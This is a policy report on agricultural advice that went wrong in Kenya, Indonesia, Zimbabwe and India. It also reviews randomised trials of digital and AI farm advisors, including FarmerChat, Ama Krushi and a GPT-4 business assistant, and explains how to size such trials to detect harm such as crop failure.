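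### Kenya's maize package

Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture advised maize farmers to plant hybrid seed with fertiliser and to add more fertiliser (top dressing) when the plants were knee-high. On experimental farms, hybrid seed and fertiliser had raised yields by 40% to 100%. *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2008) tested whether the package was profitable on ordinary farms.

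The trials began in July 2000 in Busia, a poor district in western Kenya, with farmers chosen at random from lists of parents at local schools. Each farmer had three adjacent plots of 30 square metres. In the first two trials, one plot got the full package, one got only top dressing, and one got traditional seed and no fertiliser. Field workers helped apply the inputs and weighed the harvest, but the farmers otherwise worked as usual. Several trials also compared different amounts of top dressing, measured in teaspoons per planting hole.

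| What the plot received | Average yield gain | Average return on the money spent | 95% range for the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon of top dressing | 28% | +5% | −71% to +81% |
| ½ teaspoon | 48% | +36% | +3% to +69% |
| 1 teaspoon (the official dose) | 63% | −11% | −27% to +6% |
| Full official package | 91% | −39% | −59% to −19% |

The package nearly doubled the harvest and still lost money, because the extra maize was worth less than the seed and fertiliser. Based on the averages, a farmer who used it on a typical 0.93 acres would have spent about 11,900 shillings to grow extra maize worth about 7,200. The loss is more than half the value of an ordinary harvest, about 8,000 shillings. Farmers who sold straight after the harvest would have lost more, because Duflo and colleagues valued maize at its price just before the next harvest, when it is scarce.

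Half a teaspoon of top dressing was profitable, but a whole teaspoon lost money. If half a teaspoon cost $1, it produced $1.36 worth of maize, while a whole teaspoon cost $2 and produced $1.78 worth. The second half-teaspoon added only about 42 cents' worth of maize.

The package probably did much less damage than these returns suggest, because few farmers followed the advice. In the year before the survey, 24% of the farmers had used fertiliser and 17% had used hybrid seed. Most also passed up the half-teaspoon, which would have earned them about 1,100 shillings, more than a month's farm wages, so their low use of the package isn't good evidence that they knew it didn't pay. In related experiments, Duflo and colleagues found that farmers bought more fertiliser if they could order it right after the harvest, which suggests that many had trouble saving for it. If the official dose also put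 some farmers off fertiliser altogether, the earnings they missed may have been its main cost.

The ministry still recommended the package in 2008, about seven years after its trials ended, although some extension agents were already recommending half a teaspoon. The trials showed the mistake with only 85 comparisons, but they had to measure costs as well as maize, because the yields alone agreed with the results from experimental farms. The finding may not hold for other places, seasons or prices. The maize package that Laajaj and colleagues later tested in western Kenya was profitable for most farmers.

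### Insecticides and the brown planthopper in Indonesia

Between the 1960s and the mid-1980s, Indonesia went from being the world's largest rice importer to growing all the rice it needed. The government promoted high-yielding varieties and pesticides together. It subsidised pesticides, offered cheap credit for packages of inputs and did some of the spraying itself, according to a case study from the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. Soekarna, writing in the early 1980s, credited BIMAS and INSUS, the national programmes that delivered the recommended methods, with an 8% rise in rice production in 1981, but still listed the brown planthopper, an insect that sucks sap from rice plants, among the main limits on the harvest.

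The insecticides were making the planthopper infestation worse. Nearly 100 natural enemies attack the planthopper, from spiders to tiny parasites, and many insecticides harm these enemies more than they harm the planthopper, according to Asian Scientist's *Fast-Breeding Insect Devastates Java’s Rice*.

Suppose planthoppers multiply tenfold each generation and their enemies eat 90% of them, so the population stays constant. A farmer then sprays, killing 90% of the planthoppers and all their enemies. She sees dead insects and concludes the spray worked. One generation later the planthoppers are back to their old number, and after two generations there are ten times as many as before she sprayed, so she sprays again. These figures are invented, but this can happen in a real field even if no planthopper is resistant to the insecticide.

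Indonesia had its first serious planthopper outbreak in 1974–75 and a particularly severe one in 1985–86. It lost over a million tonnes of rice to the insect in 1977, and in 1986 planthoppers infested about 200,000 hectares despite heavy spraying, according to India Environment Portal's *Tarnished terrain*. A million tonnes is about 5% of the country's 1981 harvest. The Convention on Biological Diversity's case study puts the damage from pests at $1.5 billion.

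Spraying caused only some of this damage. Many farmers also grew the same few rice varieties, and in 1977 IR26, a variety that was supposed to resist the planthopper, lost its resistance within three months. But the insecticides were probably a bad investment. Heong and Sogawa, in *Management strategies for key insect pests of rice*, cite a 1990 study that counted all the costs of using insecticides on rice and found that the costs outweighed the benefits.

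In 1986, President Soeharto banned 57 pesticides. The government also cut its support for pesticides, partly because an oil shock had strained its budget, and began teaching farmers to inspect their fields and protect the planthopper's natural enemies. Planthoppers caused less trouble for about the next 20 years.

The policy had lasted more than a decade after the first serious outbreak. By 1984, field research had shown that insecticides killed the planthopper's enemies and let it multiply, but the policy seems to have changed only after a disaster. Peter Kenmore, who led the rice pest programme of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), told the journalist Elizabeth Pisani that reports of crop failure "were pouring in" before the decree.

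Researchers could have found the error much earlier by comparing sprayed and unsprayed fields, counting insects for the whole season and weighing the rice. If they had checked only three days after spraying, they would have found fewer planthoppers and concluded that the advice was right.

The correction did not last. Pisani reported that ministers were reconsidering the ban after an outbreak of another pest, the stem borer, although the agriculture minister said he remained committed to the new approach. In 2001, pesticides were still expensive enough to make farmers cautious, according to *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*. Pesticides later became cheaper, and the planthopper returned.

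### The Zimbabwean drought that didn't come

In September 1997, meteorologists from eleven southern African countries met foreign experts in Kadoma, Zimbabwe, to agree on a forecast for the coming season. A strong El Niño had developed, and recent ones had brought low rainfall to much of the region. The group gave Zimbabwe's January to March rains a 50% chance of being below normal, 35% near normal and 15% above normal, compared with a historical chance of 33% for each. In a statement published by the US weather and ocean agency (NOAA, 1997), they warned that the models disagreed in some areas and that local rainfall could differ from the forecast.

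Much of this caution didn't reach farmers. The media warned of catastrophic crop failures, and many farmers thought there would be no rain at all. FAO's *ZIMBABWE*, a crop bulletin from November 1997, reports that farmers had been advised to plant early and use drought-resistant seed. Many subsistence farmers planted only a small part of their fields, by choice or because they couldn't get credit.

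Zimbabwe's rainfall turned out to be near normal. *Reducing Vulnerability to Climate Variability in Southern Africa* (Dilley, 2000) reports that harvests across the region were slightly below average and that there was no major drought. The Kadoma forecast was consistent with this outcome, since it gave near-normal rain a 35% chance, slightly above its historical frequency. The error was in turning a 50% chance of a dry season into a prediction of disaster.

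The harm from the warnings is much harder to estimate. FAO reported in February 1998 that late rains and repeated drought warnings had together reduced planting. The maize harvest then fell by a third, from 2.2 million tonnes to 1.47 million, but FAO's *Foodcrops & Shortages* (1998) attributes the fall to erratic rainfall.

Phillips, Makaudze and Unganai (2001), in *Current and potential use of climate forecasts for resource-poor farmers in Zimbabwe*, surveyed small farmers and found that most had not acted on the forecast, even when they expected a dry season. Almost all also used traditional forecasts, which generally agreed with the official one, so some of those who planted less might have done so anyway. The survey is compatible with FAO's account, because a minority of farmers who planted much less, or who were refused loans, could still have reduced the national total. The evidence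 therefore supports the conclusion that the warnings did some harm, but it isn't enough to estimate how much they reduced the maize harvest.

According to *Applying Climate Information in Africa*, large commercial farmers used the same forecast more effectively than smallholders, and the exaggerated reports swayed them less. Their union worked with the weather service to give them probabilities suited to their decisions, while the state extension service did little further analysis for smallholders.

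The exaggeration lasted one season, and a day of interviews could have revealed it. An evaluator could have read the message to farmers, extension agents and bank staff, and asked each person how likely a normal season was. Asking only whether they understood the message would not have been enough. In a South African study described in the same report, two thirds of small-scale farmers thought they understood forecast terms, but only 22% could define them correctly.

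A false alarm can also make farmers ignore the next warning. The British research institute ODI (1999) reported that the failed drought prediction caused considerable scepticism. Forecasters then predicted above-average rain for early 1999, but rainfall was below average.

### How Indian farmers treated unreliable forecasts

Farmers don't always follow official advice that is wrong for their area. India's meteorological department has issued seasonal forecasts since the nineteenth century. Each June it predicts total rainfall from July to September, which is a different task from predicting the monsoon's arrival. *Forecasting Profitability* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2014) found that the department's forecasts of above- or below-normal rain for the whole country were right only slightly more than half the time between 1999 and 2010.

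Rosenzweig and Udry studied six villages from 2005 to 2011. The rainfall forecast had a correlation of 0.27 with the rain that fell in the four villages in Maharashtra, but it had no predictive value in the two in Andhra Pradesh.

Across all six villages, farmers spent 1.5% more on ploughing, sowing and fertiliser at the start of the season for each additional percentage point in the forecast. In the Andhra Pradesh villages, the response was less than a third of that in Maharashtra and could have been zero. A survey of 2,219 farmers across India gave similar results, with stronger responses where forecasts were more accurate.

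Farmers seem to have learned, or at least suspected, where the forecasts were useless. But even a useful forecast can leave them worse off in some years. Rosenzweig and Udry simulated a forecast with a correlation of 0.45 for a typical farmer in Aurepalle, one of the Andhra Pradesh villages. Her average profits rose by 6%, but in 14% of years she earned less than she would have with no forecast, because it had wrongly predicted good rain. Wrong forecasts of drought can be expensive too. Rosenzweig and Udry estimated that spending an extra 10,000 rupees at planting raised profits by over 50,000 rupees in the wettest year, so a farmer who held the money back would have missed that gain.

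These losses come from a model, not from observed harvests, and one of the model's main results changed between versions of the paper. Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) found that skilled forecasts made profits more variable, but the 2014 version found that they made profits less variable. Both versions found a gain in average profits.

Forecasts can also affect people who never hear them. Rosenzweig and Udry later found, in *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor*, that migration and rural wages responded to forecasts in areas where the forecasts were accurate. If one of those forecasts were wrong, labourers could lose work and farmers could lose part of their harvest.

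Comparing past forecasts with readings from village rain gauges shows where the forecasts have no value. The department could have used such a comparison to tell farmers in Andhra Pradesh not to rely on its forecast.

### What changes when the advisor is an AI

In Kenya, the ministry kept its recommendation for years after field trials had shown it to be unprofitable, and in Indonesia the government did not act until a disaster occurred. These delays mattered more than the time needed to reprint manuals and retrain agents, which may take a ministry years. An operator can correct a chatbot's advice in a day, but somebody would still have had to find the mistake and decide to act on it.

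Finer tailoring would have helped in some of these cases. An AI advisor could give a seasonal forecast only in districts where it has proved accurate, or translate a 50% chance of drought into advice for a particular farmer's crops, as the Zimbabwean union did for its members. Tailoring would have been less useful in Busia, where all the farmers needed a smaller dose of fertiliser. Duflo and colleagues tried to predict each farmer's return on fertiliser from her education, income, land, location and experience with fertiliser, and explained only 8% of the variation. Part of the unexplained variation was measurement error from the tiny plots, but an AI advisor with the same data could not have done much better.

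AI advice can spread faster than earlier advice, which can cancel out the benefit of correcting it faster. Suppose extension agents give a bad recommendation to 50,000 more farmers each season, and the farmers keep following it until the government withdraws it after six seasons. Counting each farmer once per season, they will have followed it 1.05 million times. If an AI advisor gives the same recommendation to a million farmers in its first season and they all follow it, the damage is almost as great, even if the operator corrects the advice right after the harvest.

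When advice spreads slowly, farmers also have time to see how it works for their neighbours. In the example with extension agents, 50,000 farmers try the advice first, and the rest can see how those harvests turn out. In the example with the AI advisor, a million farmers buy their inputs before anyone has harvested.

How much protection this removes depends on how easily farmers can see the mistake. A herbicide that kills sesame does so within days, so neighbours would soon hear about it. But farmers cannot easily tell from a tall maize crop that the fertiliser cost more than the extra grain was worth, and an Indonesian farmer who saw dead planthoppers had good reason to recommend the spray.

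Forecasts are especially hard to judge from experience. Suppose a farmer thinks it equally likely that a yearly forecast is right 80% of the time or only 50% of the time. If the true figure is 50%, she will need about 13 seasons, on average, to become 95% sure of it. Her neighbours' experience adds little, because they all get the same rain. Indian farmers had more than a century to judge their government's forecasts, but an AI service might replace its model several times in 13 years. What farmers learned about the old model might not apply to the new one.

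Supporters of early deployment can fairly point out that human institutions made all of these mistakes, and that even an imperfect forecast raised average profits in Rosenzweig and Udry's simulation. An AI advisor could also collect results from a million farmers after one season, far more than any ministry had. Those results would help the operator find mistakes sooner if it measured costs and harvests, but counting the questions asked and the satisfied users would not have exposed the mistake in Busia or on Java. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for advice whose harm farmers can't easily see, such as fertiliser doses, routine spraying and seasonal forecasts.

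## What randomised trials show, and what harm they can miss

A randomised trial can detect losses that farmers can't easily see for themselves. Chance decides which farmers or villages get the advice, so the two groups have, on average, the same soil, weather and skill. Results from the group without advice can therefore be used to estimate how the advised group would have done without it.

Most completed trials of digital farm advice tested messages that people had written or checked. These trials are good evidence on whether advice by phone can help farmers, but weaker evidence on chatbots, which write a new answer to each question. Most were also designed to measure average gains, and a trial large enough to do that can still miss serious harm to a few farmers.

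### Six text-message experiments in East Africa

*Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, six experiments that tested the simplest kind of advice with more than 128,000 people in maize-growing areas of Kenya and Rwanda. A public agency, a social enterprise and a research non-profit ran the programmes between 2015 and 2019. All six recommended agricultural lime, which makes soil less acidic, and four also recommended fertiliser.

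The researchers counted purchases instead of relying on what farmers said they had bought. The social enterprise sold inputs itself, so it had sales records. In the other programmes, farmers with and without the messages got discount coupons, and the researchers counted how many each group used in local shops.

The messages multiplied the odds of following a recommendation by 1.22 (95% interval 1.16 to 1.29). If 10% of farmers would have bought lime without the messages, this would raise the share to about 12%. The average gain across the six experiments was also about two percentage points. A trial would need around 3,800 farmers in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 12% reliably, so small trials could easily miss an effect of this size.

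The effect on purchases faded after one season unless farmers got the messages again. Repeating a message helped a little. Telling farmers that the recommendation came from local soil data made no detectable difference, and neither did a phone call from a field officer.

Fabregas and colleagues had no yield data, so they used agronomists' estimates of what the inputs add to a harvest, and calculated that a large programme could return about $46 for each dollar spent. Text messages are so cheap that the programme would be worthwhile even if the true yield gains were much smaller. But farmers must also earn back what they spend on the inputs. If lime loses them money, the programme harms them, however little the messages cost.

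### When adoption counts a mistake as a success

Many trials measure adoption, the share of farmers who follow a recommended practice. Adoption responds quickly and costs less to measure than a harvest, but it rises whenever more farmers follow the recommendation, even if the recommendation is wrong.

Suppose a chatbot persuades an extra 200 of 1,000 farmers in Busia to use Kenya's old maize package. Based on the averages Duflo and colleagues found, each would lose about 4,700 shillings, or about 940,000 in total. The trial would show a 20-point rise in adoption, and a more persuasive chatbot would increase both adoption and the farmers' losses.

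Lime poses a milder version of the same problem. Agronomists generally consider soil with a pH below 5.5 too acidic for maize. On experimental plots in Kenya, lime raised yields by 5% to 75%. A farmer at the bottom of that range may not recover what she spent on lime, but a trial that measures purchases counts hers the same as any other.

Cole and Fernando (2020), in *‘Mobile’ising Agricultural Advice*, measured adoption, yields and profits in a two-year trial of a voice service for cotton farmers in India. Farmers consistently took up the inputs that the service recommended, but there was no systematic evidence of higher yields or profits. The inputs may have been unprofitable, or they may have brought a small profit that the noisy harvest data could not show, and adoption figures alone would not have revealed this uncertainty.

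Farmers' reports of adoption can also be wrong. In the East African experiments, the messages appeared to have a larger effect on lime use in surveys than in purchase records. In one programme, farmers whose answers didn't match the records were less able to name the shop where they said they bought lime, and more likely to name one that didn't stock it at the time. Some may have bought it elsewhere. For fertiliser, there was no significant gap between surveys and records, so an evaluator can't apply a standard correction.

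Adoption is a reasonable early measure if other evidence already shows that the practice is profitable on fields like the farmer's. It is more useful if agronomists judge whether each recommendation is right for the field before anyone looks at what farmers did. A rise in adoption of the wrong recommendations would then be a warning of harm.

### Ama Krushi and crop losses in Odisha

*The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Ama Krushi, a free phone service that PxD built with the state government of Odisha, India. Farmers got weekly recorded messages and could leave questions on a hotline for local agronomists to answer. The trial tracked the effects of the advice through to the harvest. Two of the four researchers work for PxD, and a third sits on its board.

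The team recruited 13,675 rice farmers and offered the service to a random half. It then surveyed one cohort of 5,204 about the main seasons of 2021 and 2022. Farmers with the service reported yields 1.7% higher and harvests 4.1% larger on average. *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025), by Precision Development (PxD), puts the harvest gain at about 100 kg of rice, worth $39 at retail prices. The service cost $0.37 per farmer per year when PxD handed it over to the state.

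The researchers also asked about crop losses, but only in the second season. Of the farmers without the service, 61% had lost some rice, and about a third of those had lost more than half their crop. Such severe losses were 10% less common among farmers with the service, affecting about 18 in 100 instead of 20. Severe losses from pests, disease and weather other than floods were nearly 25% less common.

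The benefit depended on the weather. In 2021, heavy rain submerged many plots in seven of the 15 blocks, and harvests there were about 9% larger with the service. In 2022, the service reduced severe losses by 21% in seven blocks that got too little rain, but made almost no difference where a river flooded early in the season.

These results support the case for early deployment, because the service already reached millions of farmers and reduced a serious kind of harm. But government agronomists regularly reviewed its messages, and only 4% of farmers who were offered the service submitted a question in the first season. The trial mostly tested reviewed broadcasts, so it provides little evidence about a chatbot that answers farmers without human review.

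The figures also come from farmers' own reports, which the team had hoped to check by satellite. It mapped the main rice plot of each of the 13,675 farmers and used 1,247 crop cuts to train a model to estimate yields from satellite images. This method was supposed to detect a 3% yield gain and keep farmers who stopped answering surveys in the data.

The satellite estimates showed a gain in the first year and none in the second. The plots averaged 0.14 hectares, which makes yields hard to estimate by satellite. A bigger problem was that farmers changed how much of a plot they planted from season to season, so the boundaries from the first survey went out of date. Reported yields agreed with the satellite estimates on the effect when calculated with the original plot sizes, but not when calculated with the areas farmers said they had planted that season.

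The images did help the team check whether farmers who dropped out had distorted the survey results, and apparently they hadn't. But the evidence that severe crop loss fell still depends on what farmers reported. A future trial would need to map the planted area again each season.

Profits were even harder to measure. Cole and colleagues collected data on costs and sales from some farmers in the first season and found signs of a profit gain in areas hit by heavy rain. They say that measuring profits precisely would have taken a survey about ten times larger.

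### Personalised advice against general advice

AI advisors are meant to tailor advice to each farmer. In *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories*, Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer (2024) tested whether tailoring helps, using human agronomists, in 100 villages in the Indian state of Haryana and 157 in Kenya. Farmers in half of the villages could send photographs of their crops and get personal advice, usually within two days, while farmers in the other half got general advice. The trial had about 3,250 farmers and lasted three seasons.

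Personal advice did not significantly improve knowledge, yields, crop damage, profits or income. The farmers who got it didn't find it more relevant or personal than the others found theirs. In both groups, farmers who read more of their messages did better, but they may have been more careful farmers to begin with. The researchers matched them with similar farmers who read less, but matching can only correct for differences that the survey recorded.

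Both groups had advice, so the trial doesn't show whether advice is useful or harmful compared with no advice. Farmers with personal advice used slightly less fertiliser and pesticide. That would be a benefit if they had been using too much, and a harm if they had been using too little.

Personalised advice has worked elsewhere. *One Size Fits All?*, a trial of an app for Nigerian rice growers, found that households given personalised fertiliser advice raised their yields by 7% and their profits by 10%. A likely reason for the difference is that the app replaced blanket fertiliser rates, which suit many African fields badly, whereas a general message about weeding or pests may already suit most farmers. Personalisation seems most valuable where the right advice varies a lot between fields.

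### Good and bad news about the monsoon

A forecast can affect two neighbours in opposite ways, depending on what each expected. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range forecasts as climate adaptation*, tested a forecast of the monsoon's arrival in 250 villages in Telangana, India. Farmers in 100 villages got the forecast about 40 days before the monsoon, early enough to change what they planted. Another 100 villages got no forecast, and 50 got insurance instead, as a benchmark.

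The researchers first asked farmers when they expected the monsoon to arrive. A forecast was good news if it predicted an earlier monsoon than the farmer expected, because that meant a longer season, and bad news if it predicted a later one. The table combines their results with figures from the IGC, a research centre on economic growth, and from the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025).

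| Outcome | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | Up | Down 22% |
| Spending before harvest | Up 34% | Down 10% |
| Fertiliser | – | Down 30% |
| Farm profits | Up, for farmers whom flooding did not affect | Down |
| Business outside the farm | Down | Up |

If half of the farmers had received good news and half bad, total spending would have risen by about 12%, and an average across all of them would not have shown that many had spent less.

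Farm profits fell after bad news, but farmers also earned money elsewhere, so the fall alone doesn't show that they were harmed. The Innovation Commission reports that the forecasts raised food consumption by 7% overall and also raised a broader index of well-being. If a trial had measured only farm profits, a sensible move into other work could have looked like a loss. But a farmer who spends more after good news has more to lose if a flood follows, and a forecast of the monsoon's arrival doesn't predict floods.

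The results also suggest what a wrong forecast could do. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (2025), a later version of the paper, stresses that farmers' beliefs drive their decisions. A forecast that wrongly predicted a late monsoon could therefore lead farmers to leave about a fifth of their land unplanted in a good year. In a presentation, Burlig and colleagues said the forecast had been right in each of the last ten years. That is a good record, but it is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%.

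### An AI advisor for Kenyan entrepreneurs

The closest completed trial of a general AI advisor involved small businesses. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which in 2023 gave a random half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a WhatsApp assistant that used the language model GPT-4. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other half got business guides, which hardly anyone used. The researchers measured revenue and profits in four surveys over two months.

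The assistant had no detectable average effect. The main estimates were close to zero, and one had a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.16 standard deviations. Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to split the sample by how well the businesses were doing before the trial. With the assistant, the stronger half did about 15% better and the weaker half about 8% worse. Each figure comes from only about 320 entrepreneurs, so both are rough.

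The weaker and stronger halves of the businesses asked similar questions and got similar suggestions, but acted on different ones. Weaker businesses tended to pick general advice, such as cutting prices and spending on advertising, while stronger ones found changes that suited them, such as another source of power during blackouts. Testing the answers alone would not have shown this difference, because both halves got much the same advice.

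The result may not carry over to farming. The researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements, and the typical participant was 26 years old, had a degree and had run a business for a year. Mistakes could also cost more in farming, because a shopkeeper who cuts her prices can see within days that she is losing money and raise them again, while a farmer may not learn until harvest that her fertiliser didn't pay for itself. A farm service with a checked library and a newer model might make fewer poor suggestions than GPT-4 did in 2023. And a farmer who asks for a dose usually gets one number, which leaves her less room to choose badly but also less chance to reject a bad suggestion.

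The trial is still a good reason to split farmers by their earlier harvests before looking at the results, because the assistant would have looked harmless without that split.

### FarmerChat trials in Kenya and Ethiopia

Two cluster-randomised trials now under way will test FarmerChat itself. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is the registration for the Kenyan trial, and *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) is the registration for the Ethiopian one.

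| | Kenya | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Nakuru County | 15 districts of Oromia |
| Villages | 600 | 317 |
| Farmers | 3,000 | about 2,600 |
| What differs between villages | Whether farmers get the app, and whether they see a motivational video | Whether extension agents learn to use the app, and whether they introduce it to farmers |
| Main outcomes | Use of extension, knowledge, adoption, decision-making | Use of the app, knowledge, confidence, adoption, productivity |
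| Planned end | March 2027 | January 2028 |

Neither these two trials nor the Nigerian trial of advice that states the risk seems to have published results yet. Another Kenyan study will compare farmers and rural advisers who use a language model with others who don't, according to J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*. Its pilot runs until January 2027. One partner is a fertiliser company, so it will be especially important to measure farmers' profits as well as their purchases.

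Knowledge, confidence and adoption could all rise in the FarmerChat trials even if some of the advice were wrong. Productivity is a better check, but a farmer can harvest more and still lose money, as in Busia. The Kenyan trial lists income only as a secondary outcome. Neither registration mentions crop failure, debt or pesticide poisoning.

In the Ethiopian trial's registration, the minimum detectable effect for farm revenue is 21,900 birr a year, or about 21% of the average of 103,346 birr. This is the smallest true effect that a trial of its size would have an 80% chance of detecting. It is large because revenue varies so much between farms. The standard deviation implied by the registration is about 122,000 birr, which is more than the average.

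If FarmerChat reduced average revenue by less than 21%, the trial could easily miss it.

| True average loss of revenue | Chance that the trial detects it |
|---|---|
| 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 15% | 51% |
| 21% | about 80% |

If wrong advice made an extra three farmers in every 100 lose their whole crop, average revenue would fall by only about 3%, and a trial would almost certainly show no significant difference.

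The trial may also be less able to detect changes in adoption than it appears. According to its registration, it can detect a 3.5-percentage-point change in the share of farmers using fertiliser, from a starting level of 45%, and this equals 0.17 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome at 45%, 0.17 standard deviations is about 8.5 points. The 3.5-point figure could be right if the researchers measure fertiliser use another way, for example as village averages.

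### How many farmers it takes to detect harm

Counting failed crops directly is a better way to find this kind of harm than looking for a fall in average revenue. If crops fail for a share p₁ of farmers without the advice and p₂ with it, the number of farmers needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise in crop failure from 5% to 8%:

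n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

Farmers in a village share rain, pests and often advice, so their crop failures can be related, but the calculation above assumes they are not. A trial with m farmers per village and a correlation of ρ within villages needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many farmers, by the same reasoning as in the variance formula for correlated errors. With 20 farmers per village and a correlation of 0.1, that is 2.9 times as many, or about 3,060 per group.

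| Rise in crop failure | Farmers per group if unrelated | Farmers per group in villages of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 1,250 |
| 5% to 8% | 1,055 | 3,060 |
| 5% to 6.5% | 3,770 | 10,940 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,150 | 23,600 |

A trial normally counts everyone who was offered the service, including those who never use it. If the advice raises crop failure from 5% to 8% among users, but only half of the farmers use it, the rate in the whole group rises only to 6.5%. Detecting a rise of 1.5 points instead of 3 requires more than three times as many farmers.

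Spreading the farmers over more villages reduces the number a trial needs. With five farmers in each village, the multiplier falls from 2.9 to 1.4, and a trial needs only about 1,480 farmers per group to detect a rise in crop failure from 5% to 8%. The Kenyan FarmerChat trial has five farmers per village, with 1,500 farmers in villages with the app and 1,500 in villages without it. It is therefore just large enough to detect that rise, if its researchers count failed crops and few farmers drop out. The Ethiopian trial has about eight farmers per village and fewer than 900 in each of its three groups, so comparing two of the groups would usually detect a rise only if it was from 5% to nearly 10%.

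The assumed correlation of 0.1 is close to what the Ethiopian trial's figures imply for revenue, but crop failure could be more clustered, because a drought or hailstorm can ruin a whole village. At a correlation of 0.3, the number of farmers needed would rise from 3,060 to about 7,070. Researchers can estimate the correlation from earlier surveys before they decide how many villages to recruit.

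Even a trial of the recommended size would have a one-in-five chance of missing a real rise in crop failure from 5% to 8%. Researchers commonly accept that risk when testing for benefits. But for a service that a million farmers will use, that rise would mean 30,000 more failed crops, so a funder might reasonably ask for a 90% or 95% chance of detecting it.

### Why one season is close to a single draw

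Adding farmers to a trial doesn't help much if they all share the same season, region and software. Suppose an AI advisor has a 10% chance each season of giving everyone a harmful planting date. A one-season trial has a 90% chance of missing this, whether it includes 3,000 farmers or 300,000. A trial would need to run for 29 independent seasons to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful season (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05).

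Even when nothing goes badly wrong, the benefit of the advice varies from season to season. Suppose the advice is worth $10 a year to the average farmer in the long run, but the average gain in a single season typically differs from that by $20. A trial's estimate of the long-run gain then has two sources of error, and their squares add to give the square of the total error.

| Trial | Error from the choice of farmers | Error from the choice of season | Total error |
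|---|---|---|---|
| One season | $5 | $20 | $20.60 |
| One season, four times as many farmers | $2.50 | $20 | $20.20 |
| Four seasons, same total number of farmers | $5 | $10 | $11.20 |

The confidence interval of a one-season trial normally includes only the $5. It correctly describes that year, but a reader who uses it to forecast other years will be much too confident.

The amounts are invented, but the results from Odisha varied in the same way. Ama Krushi helped where there was too much rain in 2021 and where there was too little in 2022, but not where the river flooded. A trial that covered only the flooded areas would have found no benefit, even with more farmers.

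The software can also change during or after a trial. The Kenyan FarmerChat trial began giving farmers the app in November 2025, and Digital Green released a rebuilt version in July 2026. If farmers in the trial got the update, the results will combine data from two versions, and farmers may be using a third by the time the results are published. A good result would still support the general approach, but it couldn't rule out an error that a later update introduced.

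Trials in different regions are only partly independent tests of an advisory system, because they share the same base model. A trial in a second region can show that a soil map or planting calendar works only in the first, but not that the base model is wrong about a herbicide in both. Questioning the model directly is a cheaper way to find that kind of error than adding villages to the trial.

### Designing a trial to find harm

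Researchers should name a few harms before the trial starts and say how they will measure each one. For a general farm advisor, these could be a harvest less than half of what the farmer usually gets, spending on inputs that the crop didn't repay, a new debt or a forced sale of animals, and illness after spraying. If researchers instead chose among 20 unrelated harms after seeing the data, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result by luck.

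Correcting for testing several outcomes makes real harm harder to detect. With five harms and the simplest correction, a trial needs about 50% more farmers to compensate. Researchers may do better to choose one main harm and treat the others as warnings to follow up. If they care only about an increase in harm, they could also use a one-sided test, which lowers the number of farmers needed from 1,055 to about 830 but can't establish that the service reduces crop failure.

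A report should also give the largest increase in harm that the trial can't rule out. Suppose crops fail for 5.0% of 1,055 unrelated farmers without an advisor and 5.5% of 1,055 with one. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +2.4 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out 24,000 extra failures per million farmers. Reporting only "no significant harm" would be accurate but would mislead readers about the risk.

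An average can hide large losses among a few farmers, so researchers should also compare the lowest incomes in the two groups. In the earlier example, where 90 farmers in 100 gain $30 and ten lose $150, suppose all would otherwise have earned $200. The average rises, but the farmer 5% from the bottom earns $50 instead of $200. This comparison can still miss harm if the advice rescues some poor households and ruins as many others. Splitting farmers by irrigation, schooling or earlier harvests can reveal some of these cases, as a similar split did for the Kenyan entrepreneurs.

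Capping extreme values, a common statistical precaution, can hide the worst losses. Before calculating average profits, Cole and colleagues replaced the lowest 2.5% of values with the value at that cutoff, and did the same for the highest 2.5%. This stops a few extreme or mistaken figures from dominating the average. But if the lower cutoff were a loss of $100, a household that lost $1,000 would count as having lost $100. Researchers looking for harm should also report the unadjusted losses, and phone or visit the households concerned to check the figures.

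Evaluators should also look for farmers who drop out of the survey. In Odisha, 20% of the surveyed cohort completed neither follow-up, although dropping out was equally common with and without the service. Suppose 5% of crops fail among the farmers who can be reached, in both groups, and among the missing farmers who didn't have the service. If 20% of crops fail among the missing farmers who did have it, the true failure rate is 8% with the service and 5% without, but the survey shows no difference. Visiting even a small random sample of the missing farmers would help to detect this.

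Advice also spreads to farmers who were never offered it. The Innovation Commission describes a trial in Pakistan in which farmers adjusted to forecasts that only their neighbours had received. This is good if the forecast is right, but it makes harm harder to measure. Suppose wrong advice raises crop failure from 5% to 8% among farmers who follow it, and a third of the comparison group hears it from neighbours and follows it too. Crop failure in the comparison group rises to 6%, and the measured harm falls from 3 percentage points to 2. The trial would then need about 2,550 farmers per group instead of 1,055, even before allowing for similar outcomes among farmers in the same village.

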